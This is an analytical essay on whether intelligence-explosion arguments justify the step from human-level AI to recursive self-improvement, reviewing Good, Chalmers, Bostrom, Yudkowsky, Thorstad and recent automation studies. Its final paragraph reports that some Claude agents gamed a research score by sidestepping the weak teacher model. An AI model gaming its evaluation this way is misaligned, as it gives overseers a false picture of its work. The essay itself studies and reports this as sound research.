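# From human-level AI to recursive self-improvement: is the step in intelligence explosion arguments justified?

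## What the argument claims and where self-improvement enters

An intelligence explosion is a very large and very fast rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century and now appears in forecasts of AI progress, in economics and in AI companies' publications. Many versions of it begin with human-level AI, meaning AI that does some stated range of intellectual work as well as a skilled person, and end with machines far more capable than any person. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is supposed to connect the two. In RSI, an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. RSI that needs no human work is called full RSI.

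### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, such a machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Human intelligence would fall far behind, and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

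With human-level AI as the starting point, the argument runs as follows:

1. Machines come to match skilled people at intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is part of intellectual work.
3. So machines design machines better than themselves.
4. So the capability of machines explodes.

Good's argument starts above human level, because an ultraintelligent machine by definition surpasses people. He addressed the gap in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since human brains were easier to make by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellect, it seemed "fairly probable" that the machine could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. In moving from human level to ultraintelligence this way, he treats intelligence as something that more money can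 buy.

Two inferences separate the first premise from the last. One goes from the ability to design machines to a supply of better machines. Good's definition partly supports this inference. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is better at design than they are, so it should be able to improve on what they made. The definition doesn't support the same conclusion for a machine that merely equals its designers, which can continue their work at their pace but not necessarily any faster. The inference also has to hold again for each later machine, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left this repetition implicit.

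The other inference, from a series of better machines to an explosion, can fail because the improvements can level off. Suppose that the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, the second designs one that is 5 per cent better, the third 2.5 per cent, and so on. However long the series continues, every machine improves on its maker, but the total improvement stays below 22 per cent. Good offered no reason to think that the gains would not shrink like this. He supported both inferences only with the word "unquestionably", and later philosophers, including David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, tried to give better arguments for them.

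Good had also used "unquestionably" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). There he imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, he wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". A note explains that by "explosive" he meant far faster than ever before in any science, so the claim is about speed and involves no infinities.

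Good was much less certain in the rest of the 1962 essay. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that were "fantastically useful" for information retrieval and translation but uninspired by gifted human standards. Another note raises the possibility that a brain above a certain size would run into insuperable problems of organisation. He thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist, which was a reasonable bet for its time but is hard to square with "unquestionably". In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, too, he called it only "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century and set off an explosion within it.

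### How people improve AI systems today

In Good's argument, a machine produces a better successor by designing it. In current practice, design is a small part of building a better AI system, and most of the rest is large-scale trial and error.

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. Training adjusts the weights by running the network on enormous amounts of data. To get a better model, researchers first come up with ideas for changing the network's structure, the data or the training procedure. Engineers turn these ideas into code. The team then runs experiments, usually by training small models with and without each change and comparing them, because promising ideas often make no difference. The changes that help go into a full training run. The team then evaluates the finished model on benchmarks (standard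 sets of tasks) and in ordinary use, and uses the weaknesses it finds to develop the next round of ideas.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, divides AI development into two broad kinds of work, engineering and research. Engineering covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, while research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. For recursive self-improvement, "human-level" has to refer to this whole range of work. An AI system could match skilled people at all of it and still be a poor lawyer. It could also write excellent code but lack research judgment, the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark report roughly that pattern in Anthropic's Claude models. They say Claude matches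 or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in choosing goals.

Besides labour, the other main input is computing power, or compute, which comes in three kinds. Training compute trains the final model, experimental compute runs the trials that precede it, and inference compute runs finished models, including any AI agents a company sets to work on research. An automated researcher would therefore need inference compute to run and experimental compute to test its ideas. Experiments take a large share of compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the remaining 90 per cent went on training that did not directly shape the weights of any public product.

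Research mostly improves algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the score of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the basic task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A developer can also raise capability by using more compute with existing methods. A rising capability curve is therefore not by itself a sign of RSI, because models would have kept improving as companies bought more chips even if no AI system had ever contributed a line of code.

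### Three meanings of one term

AI systems now contribute to this work, and people disagree about whether to call that recursive self-improvement. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system called "autoresearch", in which an AI agent experiments with the training of a language model. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy applied the 20 tweaks that the agent found to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11 per cent faster. AI did speed up the training of AI, but the small model that benefited was not the agent that found the tweaks, and a person had built the set-up and chosen the goal.

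METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, went through the competing usages in a research note of 2026. Everyone, its researchers found, takes RSI to involve feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Beyond that there are at least three senses:

- **Any feedback at all.** METR lists Karpathy, Elon Musk and the forum LessWrong among those who use the term this way.
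- **Feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth**, so that the percentage rate of progress itself keeps rising. This is the usage of Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI.
- **Fully autonomous development**, with no people in the loop. Favaro and Clark define RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor in this way.

Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is under way can depend on the definition alone. In Interconnects AI's *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert sets three conditions for RSI: the loop is closed, each model yields bigger improvements than the last, and the loop continues without losing efficiency. He grants that models are becoming central to AI development but denies that this amounts to RSI, because he expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Under Karpathy's usage, the same beliefs would imply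 that RSI is well under way. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that Clark distinguished a "maximalist" RSI, in which an AI system designs its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the gains compound.

Such loose usage lets evidence for the weakest sense be mistaken for evidence for the strongest. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". It was reporting feedback of unstated strength, with people still involved. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called this "a process known as recursive self-improvement", referred to AI "building itself" and used the headline "Intelligence explosion". The article also included Clark's prediction that a model would more likely than not be training its successor in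 full by the end of 2028. A reader who understands RSI as full autonomy will conclude that Anthropic has seen the first signs of machines building their successors unaided. Four weeks later, Favaro and Clark wrote "We are not there yet" in the essay that reserves the term for machines doing this.

### Four claims in place of one

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that "RSI" cannot be made usable as a technical term. They define four narrower terms, which they say writers often conflate with each other and with RSI.

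| Claim | What it asserts |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today goes back in as an input tomorrow. |
| Automatable research | AI can make improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. |
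| Intelligence explosion | AI capability goes to infinity in a finite time. |

None of these entails the next. Feedback loops are common. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably show some such effect. A loop can run for decades because people do the parts of the work that the technology cannot, and its existence is not evidence that the technology will soon be able to do them.

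The gap between automatable research and self-sustaining acceleration is where Good's argument is weakest. If a laboratory replaces each researcher with an AI system of the same ability at the same cost, it does the same research as before. It might go on to run far more of these systems than it could ever have hired people, but then other things come into play. Ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the chips for experiments may not keep up with the supply of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as sufficient. In their models, acceleration follows only if a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than 1 per cent, and automation alone does not guarantee that. (Automatable does not mean automated, either: slow adoption or regulation could keep people in jobs that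 AI could do.)

The claims do not have to come true in the order of the table either. Self-sustaining acceleration has to occur without growth in the number of staff, but people can still do part of the research. A laboratory with a constant number of researchers, each of whom gets more done with every new model, could in principle meet the definition while AI remained unable to do the research alone. Anyone who treats full automation as the warning sign could therefore react too late.

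Acceleration can also stop well short of an explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress speeds up for a while, but even if AI cuts the compute for that process to almost nothing, the total only halves, because the other process still has to run. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. Even acceleration that never stops need not reach infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that outruns every exponential and still has a finite value at every date. The paper also expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Many people use "intelligence explosion" for something closer to what Good meant in 1962, a rise far faster than any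 before. Self-sustaining acceleration does not guarantee such a rise either, because it could fade after only doubling efficiency.

Good's sentence goes straight from automatable research to the explosion, omitting the claim needed to connect them, that the acceleration would sustain itself. A defender of the argument needs to show that AI can do the research, that more research speeds up progress even when chips are limited, that each gain is enough to produce the next, and that the loop continues far enough to matter.

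## How the classic arguments get past human-level AI

Several later authors tried to supply the reasons Good left out. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers wrote the argument out premise by premise, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Others looked for evidence in the history of computing and in human evolution.

### From human level to slightly above it

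Chalmers argues that AI will reach human level, that human-level AI will soon (within decades) lead to AI more intelligent than any person, and that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. To count as human-level, an AI only has to be as intelligent as an average person. An AI that only just met this standard couldn't do AI research, since an average person can't. The step beyond human level still works, because people can improve the AI.

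Chalmers's step from human-level AI to more intelligent systems depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making AI that can easily be improved to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from such a method, its makers will soon improve the method and get something better. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Nor is brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain, because improving it makes the copy more faithful but no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, because almost every program yet written has left room for improvement.

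This is a good argument from the record of computing, but it does not involve recursive self-improvement and would hold equally well if people made every improvement themselves. The computer scientist Toby Walsh seems to have overlooked this. In a passage that Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Walsh accuses Chalmers of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. His example is Chalmers's sentence about improving a learning algorithm, but in that sentence the people who built the AI make the improvement. Walsh's objection is stronger against the later steps, where the machines have to make the improvements.

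According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh also asked why the human level should be a special threshold. Chalmers holds that it need not be, since a system far below human level overall could start the process if it could design better systems. People are merely the clearest known example of a designer that might produce something more intelligent than itself. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel (2011) are more precise about the range of work that matters. They write that a machine clever enough to be a general household servant would leave "growth as usual", because human thinking would still set the pace. The explosion they describe starts when an AI understands its own design well enough to take a job in an AI research laboratory.

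### Proportional returns

Chalmers uses mathematical induction to get from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence. He defines δ as the gap in intelligence between the first AI above human level and its creator. If every AI in the series can create one that exceeds it by at least δ, the series will eventually reach any level of intelligence. Treating δ as a ratio works best. For example, if each AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

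Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller increases would reach a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that a fixed δ rules out such a series by definition. He is logically right, but his argument then depends on whether real machines could keep taking steps of that size.

Chalmers's argument assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis need only hold for one type of system, and for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It works for any capacity, provided that a gain in it brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have it. His example is programming ability, which will grow explosively if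 it amplifies itself in this way. Other abilities will then grow to the extent that they correlate with it.

He offers very little support for the thesis itself. He expects a 10 per cent gain in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10 per cent, and supports this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that their capacities for design differed relatively little, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

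In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Turing example comes from a single moment, the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. Thorstad also objects that the example conflates intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Thorstad adds that Turing's machines arguably had no design ability, in which case the example doesn't show one designer producing another.

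Both objections succeed. The proportionality thesis covers every generation from here to superintelligence, so it can't rest on one comparison between two people. Chalmers's paper assumes the thesis and illustrates it, and he came close to conceding this in 2012. He wrote that he had no knockdown argument and that the success of his case might depend largely on the thesis, which none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on. Chalmers also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences. Suppose that people train a teacher who surpasses all others at teaching. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this one could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubted that it would, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better need not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. Good's argument has the same form, so its defenders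 need evidence that designing AI is different.

Even with the proportionality thesis, Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are motivational, as when people or machines don't want to build successors or prevent others from doing so. Others are situational, such as disasters and shortages of resources. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. Oddly, because shortages count as defeaters, his conclusion would still be true if a laboratory with a million capable AI researchers never saw an explosion because it had too few chips for their experiments. He allows in a footnote that resource limits could also count as a lack of capacity, which would make them a problem for the thesis itself. In the main text, he says only that energy will probably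 last for many generations of AI and that something similar applies to money.

### Falling recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), has a formula in place of a single thesis. As Thorstad sets it out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that doubling a system's intelligence doubles the effort it can put into improving itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, possibly quite slowly. Bostrom gets an explosion by letting recalcitrance fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. The rate of change then depends on the square of intelligence, which goes to infinity in a finite time. In his model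 the first doubling takes 7.5 months, the thousandfold mark comes just before the end of month 18, and growth becomes infinite when that month ends. (These figures come out if outside researchers alone would double it every 18 months and the system begins by matching their effort.)

The formula helps organise the question, but the answer depends on assumptions about recalcitrance. Thorstad finds five reasons in Bostrom for expecting it to be low. Once a first brain emulation works, its makers could quickly simplify it or emulate other brains. An AI that had learned from a small body of text could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Its owners could run it on more or faster hardware. Ordinary software might be a single clever insight away from superintelligence. Or a system might cross a threshold at which general reasoning becomes its main source of improvement.

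Thorstad accepts that emulations, data and hardware could bring real gains, but sees no reason to think that those gains would be large or lasting enough to cause an explosion. He says that appeals to a single insight or a threshold merely restate the hope that an explosion will occur. These objections seem fair. Developers can use up extra text and extra chips, so these resources support a burst of progress after human level more than a sustained loop of self-improvement. Developers have also used some of these resources on the way to human level, since they already train language models on enormous amounts of text.

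Bostrom bases his case for continually falling recalcitrance on history. He asks readers to suppose that constant human effort has doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) plus advances in software. Equal effort would then have produced larger and larger absolute gains, which is what falling recalcitrance means. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Economists have found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that only enormous increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. He concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising.

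This conclusion depends on whether effort is counted per doubling or, as in Bostrom's formula, per unit of capacity. The effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, but at one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three million times over the same period. The effort per unit of capacity therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Bostrom assumed a larger fall, but this one is enough for his formula to go to infinity if intelligence keeps pace with hardware.

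Thorstad's case therefore rests mainly on his objection that intelligence does not keep pace with hardware. Transistor counts in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rose by the same amount with each doubling of transistor counts, an eighteenfold rise in effort is an eighteenfold rise in recalcitrance, and Bostrom's explosion no longer follows. The same history supports either side, depending on how one measures intelligence.

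To support his own measure, Thorstad cites work showing that exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because both use Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had warned that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Self-improvement depends on how much AI research a system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

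### Evidence from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem. The term refers to an AI using its own mental work to obtain a larger, faster or better designed mind. He illustrates the problem with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. The outcome depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. The reaction dies down if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

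In the Chicago pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, a slow rise that was possible only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and the example is more useful as a warning. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, knew his materials well enough to predict when the pile would become self-sustaining, but in Yudkowsky's view nobody understood minds well enough to make a similar prediction for AI.

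Yudkowsky sketches three positions. If most problems need exponentially more compute for each further gain, k is below one and self-improvement fizzles out. An AI that invested a million units of work would get back about 14 (the natural logarithm of a million), and reinvesting those 14 would add almost nothing. If AI systems behave like the rest of the economy, k is slightly above one. His argument for a k far above one begins with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to evolve. People also developed farming, science and computers without being able to improve the size, speed or basic algorithms of their own brains. An AI could improve all three, so he expects it to grow much faster than human civilisation has.

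This argument offers evidence for continuing returns, which Chalmers and Bostrom do not, but the evidence comes from a different process. Evolution did not get better at searching as the minds it produced became cleverer. The record may suggest that better minds were not exponentially harder to reach up to the human level. It can't show that a cleverer designer would find them proportionately faster, or how hard the search becomes beyond that level. Selection may also distort the record. Chalmers reports an objection by Carl Shulman and Bostrom to a related argument that even if the evolution of intelligence were extremely rare, anyone who asks about it would belong to a species in which it had occurred. Yudkowsky himself calls his short version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". His point about reinvestment is stronger because it identifies a real difference between AI and people,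 but the return an AI would get from investing in itself is still unknown.

Yudkowsky says the middle position, with k slightly above one, is roughly that of the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair account. On this view, the world is already full of intelligent agents who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and its economy has grown roughly exponentially. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. An AI that equalled a person would be one more contributor among more than seven billion, and most improvements to it would come from everyone else. As AI labour became cheaper and took on more of the work, the growth rate would gradually rise.

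Hanson's argument counts against a lone system racing ahead by rewriting itself, but not against very fast growth, since he predicts that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year. The comparison with one person is also much weaker if AI is easy to copy. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that once an AI had become a world expert, its owners could create a whole community of experts by copying it as often as their hardware allowed. A laboratory might then control a large share of the world's research labour, and the number of useful copies it could afford would matter more than how much any one of them contributed.

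### Ruling out the obstacles one by one

Loosemore and Goertzel argue mainly by elimination. The futurist Anders Sandberg had listed seven factors that could limit the speed of self-improvement: economic growth, investment, gathering data by experiment, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel reply to each, add a reply about quantum computing, and conclude that there is no good reason to expect the explosion to fail. They define an explosion as a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence, even if it takes a century.

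Their most interesting reply about experiments is that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that nature is too slow. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of talent and experimental speed at the same time, so the limit on experiments is probably further off. This is a reasonable argument that more researchers would help at first, but it does not show that research could go a thousand times faster. When they imagine a thousand years of science arriving in one year, they also assume that the speed of physical experiments does not become a significant factor.

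Several of the other replies depend on clock speed. According to these replies, an AI that can't improve its software can move to faster hardware, and bandwidth and the speed of light won't limit the first few orders of magnitude of speedup. Their reason is that signals pass between neurons only about once a millisecond, and electronics can run much faster. A machine that imitated a brain at the brain's own speed could gain this speedup, but present AI systems already run on fast electronic chips, so they have at least part of it before any self-improvement begins.

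Sandberg's list also omits the obstacle that matters most for the step, which is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Even if Loosemore and Goertzel are right about all seven factors, this could still prevent an explosion. They warn that the subject involves "irreducible uncertainty" and that readers should distrust firm conclusions, but they conclude that the move from an AI that understands itself to an explosion should not be in serious doubt. Their replies argue against particular limits and assume that self-improvement would continue without them.

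### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes the claim that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. Many things grow that way for a while. Extrapolating from past growth, a well-known 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026. By 2019, the United Nations was projecting that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Since long periods of accelerating growth are unusual, Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict one.

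He gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. One is that good ideas become harder to find because the easier ones are found first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. He argues that using AI researchers would not remove the problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

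Bottlenecks also limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Hardware faces physical and financial limits too. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and new semiconductor plants cost billions of dollars.

These objections are not equally strong. Harder ideas would slow any research programme with a fixed staff, but in an intelligence explosion the staff grows with every success. The loop fails only if the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the research force, and we can't tell from the drug and crop figures which would grow faster in AI. The bottleneck argument is more general because it applies however many researchers there are. But it only limits the speed of research, and a limit of ten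 times the present speed would still allow dramatic change. The limits on transistors matter most if progress depends on better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a loop in which AI systems improve through better software, without waiting for new hardware, though the systems would still need existing chips for their experiments.

### Replies to Thorstad

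The most direct published response is a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but faces much less compelling objections. They also defend strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more. It considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do in ways that matter for safety.

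Weakening the claim is a good reply to anyone who treats Thorstad's paper as a reason to ignore self-improvement. But it does little to defend Chalmers or Bostrom, whose arguments were meant to reach machines far more capable than any person. Proponents of the weaker claim also still have to show that each gain helps produce the next, since even a short burst of acceleration requires this.

When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter challenged its assumptions that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute and that these researchers can stand in for human ones. The commenter wrote that doubling a language model's compute does not make its answers twice as good, and that two copies of one system are not like two people with different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies would work on different tasks in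 parallel, so the accuracy of a single answer was the wrong comparison. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. He argued that a company has to take weaker engineers as it hires more of them, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain.

The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company made up only of Avas would share all of her blind spots. The exchange shows a gap in Thorstad's argument from performance, since slow gains in one system's ability do not rule out fast growth in the number of systems. But extra copies help only if research divides into tasks they can do at the same time and there is enough compute to test their ideas. Neither the thought experiment nor the reply provides evidence on either condition.

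### What each author offers for the step

| Author | Premise that carries the step | Support given |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, to just above human level | The method that produces human-level AI is easy to improve | Argument from the record of computing; people can do the improving |
| Chalmers, on to superintelligence | More intelligence brings proportionately more ability to design intelligence | Assumption, with Turing as an illustration |
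| Bostrom | Recalcitrance stays low, or falls, as AI improves | Plausible short-term gains, and a reading of Moore's law that depends on the measure of intelligence |
| Yudkowsky | Cognitive reinvestment more than pays for itself | Argument from human evolution, with the size of the return left open |
| Loosemore and Goertzel | An AI that understands its own design keeps improving unless something stops it | Arguments against particular limits; the premise itself is an assumption |

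## Whether AI can take over AI research

The classic arguments assume that a machine with human-level intelligence could do AI research. Researchers can test whether present systems can do so. Research counts as automatable if AI can do it at least as well as human researchers at equal cost. AI already seems to meet this standard for some parts of the work but falls well short in others, so whether it can take over AI research depends largely on how important those other parts are.

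### Why high benchmark scores are not enough

AI systems now score highly on many benchmarks of research-related work. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data from a published paper and tests whether the model can reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

In a task like this, however, someone has already done most of the research. The original researchers chose the question, decided what evidence would answer it and judged that the answer was worth publishing. Benchmark designers want to score many attempts cheaply, so they pick work that they can specify in advance, that takes hours or days instead of months, and that a program can check. Open-ended research often has none of these features. An agent can improve a score by trial and error, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended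 AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question that way.

Some developers have tried to test the whole process by submitting AI-written papers for peer review. In 2025 a system called AI Scientist-v2 got one of three papers past the acceptance threshold of an academic workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, partly because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also very inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice given the same submissions to two committees, and the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers.

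Most benchmarks therefore cover engineering and running experiments (carrying out a specified trial and analysing the results), but not research judgment.

AI agents can do a great deal once people have set up a task in this way. In *Athanor* (2026), agents were given a small base model, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and had to post-train it, or train it further into a useful assistant. People set the goal and supplied the evaluation, while the agents built their own training data, modified the training algorithms and decided what to try next. On average, the finished model matched or beat the official instruction-following version on tests that included some the agents didn't know about.

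### How the remaining human work limits the speed-up

As in Thorstad's bottleneck argument, the work that AI does not take over limits how much faster research can go. The formula for this limit comes from computing and is known as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time without AI. Let *p* be the share of that time spent on tasks that AI can take over, and *s* the number of times faster that AI does them. The tasks left to people still take 1 − *p*, and the AI's tasks now take *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new gives:

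Speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80 per cent of the work on a project 50 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.016 = 0.216 of the original time, a speed-up of about 4.6 times. The work left to people now takes up 93 per cent of that time. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only to just under 5. If the AI instead took over half of people's remaining work, still at 50 times their speed, the speed-up would rise to about 8.5.

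| Share of work AI takes over | AI 10 times faster | AI 50 times faster | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 50 | no limit |

Here *p* is the share of working time that the automated tasks took before AI arrived, so it can't be inferred from the share of code that AI writes. Time spent checking the AI's work also reduces the speed-up. If checking took a tenth as long as the automated tasks used to take, the speed-up in the example would fall from 4.6 to 3.4. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code.

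The formula applies only if the tasks are done one after another and the mix of work stays the same. A laboratory could change the mix by doing more of the work that AI speeds up. For example, it might run a hundred quick experiments where a good researcher would have chosen one. If extra experiments can replace judgment, the real speed-up could exceed the figure in the table.

### Anthropic's tests of research ability

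Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

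Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more informative, since all of them were given the same task, and the lead over a person given a working day is large. In terms of Amdahl's law, the test shows that *s* can be high for one kind of task but provides no evidence about *p*.

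Anthropic has also given agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is cleverer than they are. A method is scored by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's performance (0 per cent) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100 per cent). Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Nine Claude agents then closed 97 per cent in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

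The agents did more than engineering, since they came up with their own ideas and designed their own experiments. But people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The two researchers were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones, so the 23 per cent is a poor guide to what people could have achieved with the same freedom and as many hours.

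People also gave each agent a different starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Some agents tried to game the score. One had the strong model pick the most common answer to a maths problem, which was usually right, without using the weak teacher. The researchers disqualified such entries.

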